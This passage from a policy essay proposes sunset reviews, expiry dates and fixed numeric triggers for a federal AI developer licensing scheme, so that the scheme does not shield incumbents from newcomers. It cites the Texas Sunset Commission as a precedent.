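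Reviews can be useful even when they rarely lead to repeal, since some licenses deserve to survive and a review can improve them. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2016–2017* (2017) reports that legislators adopted most of the changes their reviewers proposed in that cycle and enacted 17 bills. Since 2013, Texas reviewers have also had to consider whether each occupational license is the least restrictive adequate rule, whether private certification could replace it, and how it affects competition. Reviewers of an AI license should consider the same questions.

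Congress should make the power to refuse AI developers a license expire, perhaps after five years, but leave incident reports and emergency orders in place. If Congress then did nothing, the licensing scheme would become a register. Incumbents would have to win a vote to keep the barrier, whereas inaction favored the licensing boards. A deadlocked Congress could also let a useful safeguard lapse, so the reviewer could be allowed to extend the licensing power once, for a year, after finding that it had stopped a specific dangerous release.

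### Who should review, and what should trigger a change

The GAO should collect the figures, and economists from the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department's Antitrust Division should interpret them. They should have legal access to the licensing body's files. Neither the licensing body nor a panel of license holders should conduct the review. A competition agency may undervalue safety, so the reviewer should also report which dangers were caught through licensing that would have been missed under a registration system with emergency orders.

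The law should set the triggers in advance, before anyone knows whom they will embarrass. The numbers below are starting points, and officials should adjust them to the size of the market:

| Finding | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Newcomers' median wait, including pending cases, is more than twice that of incumbents for a year | More examiners, and an outside check of every pending file |
| A newcomer is refused, or withdraws, and the file names no unmet criterion | The tribunal reopens the case at the applicant's request |
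| Fees and assessments cost the smallest covered developer more than 1 percent of its AI spending | Higher dollar thresholds or lower fees |
| No firm reaches the threshold in three years while several are on their way up | A full competition review, published within six months |
| Any developer waits more than 60 days for an assessor | No penalties for that developer, and a government team does the assessment |

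When a trigger is met, the licensing body should have 60 days to make the change or publish its reasons for refusing, and the applicants affected should be able to challenge those reasons in court. The three-year trigger is the least reliable because training costs alone could produce the same result, so it should lead only to an investigation. Delays and unexplained refusals are caused by the scheme itself, regardless of training costs, so officials should correct them after a single case.
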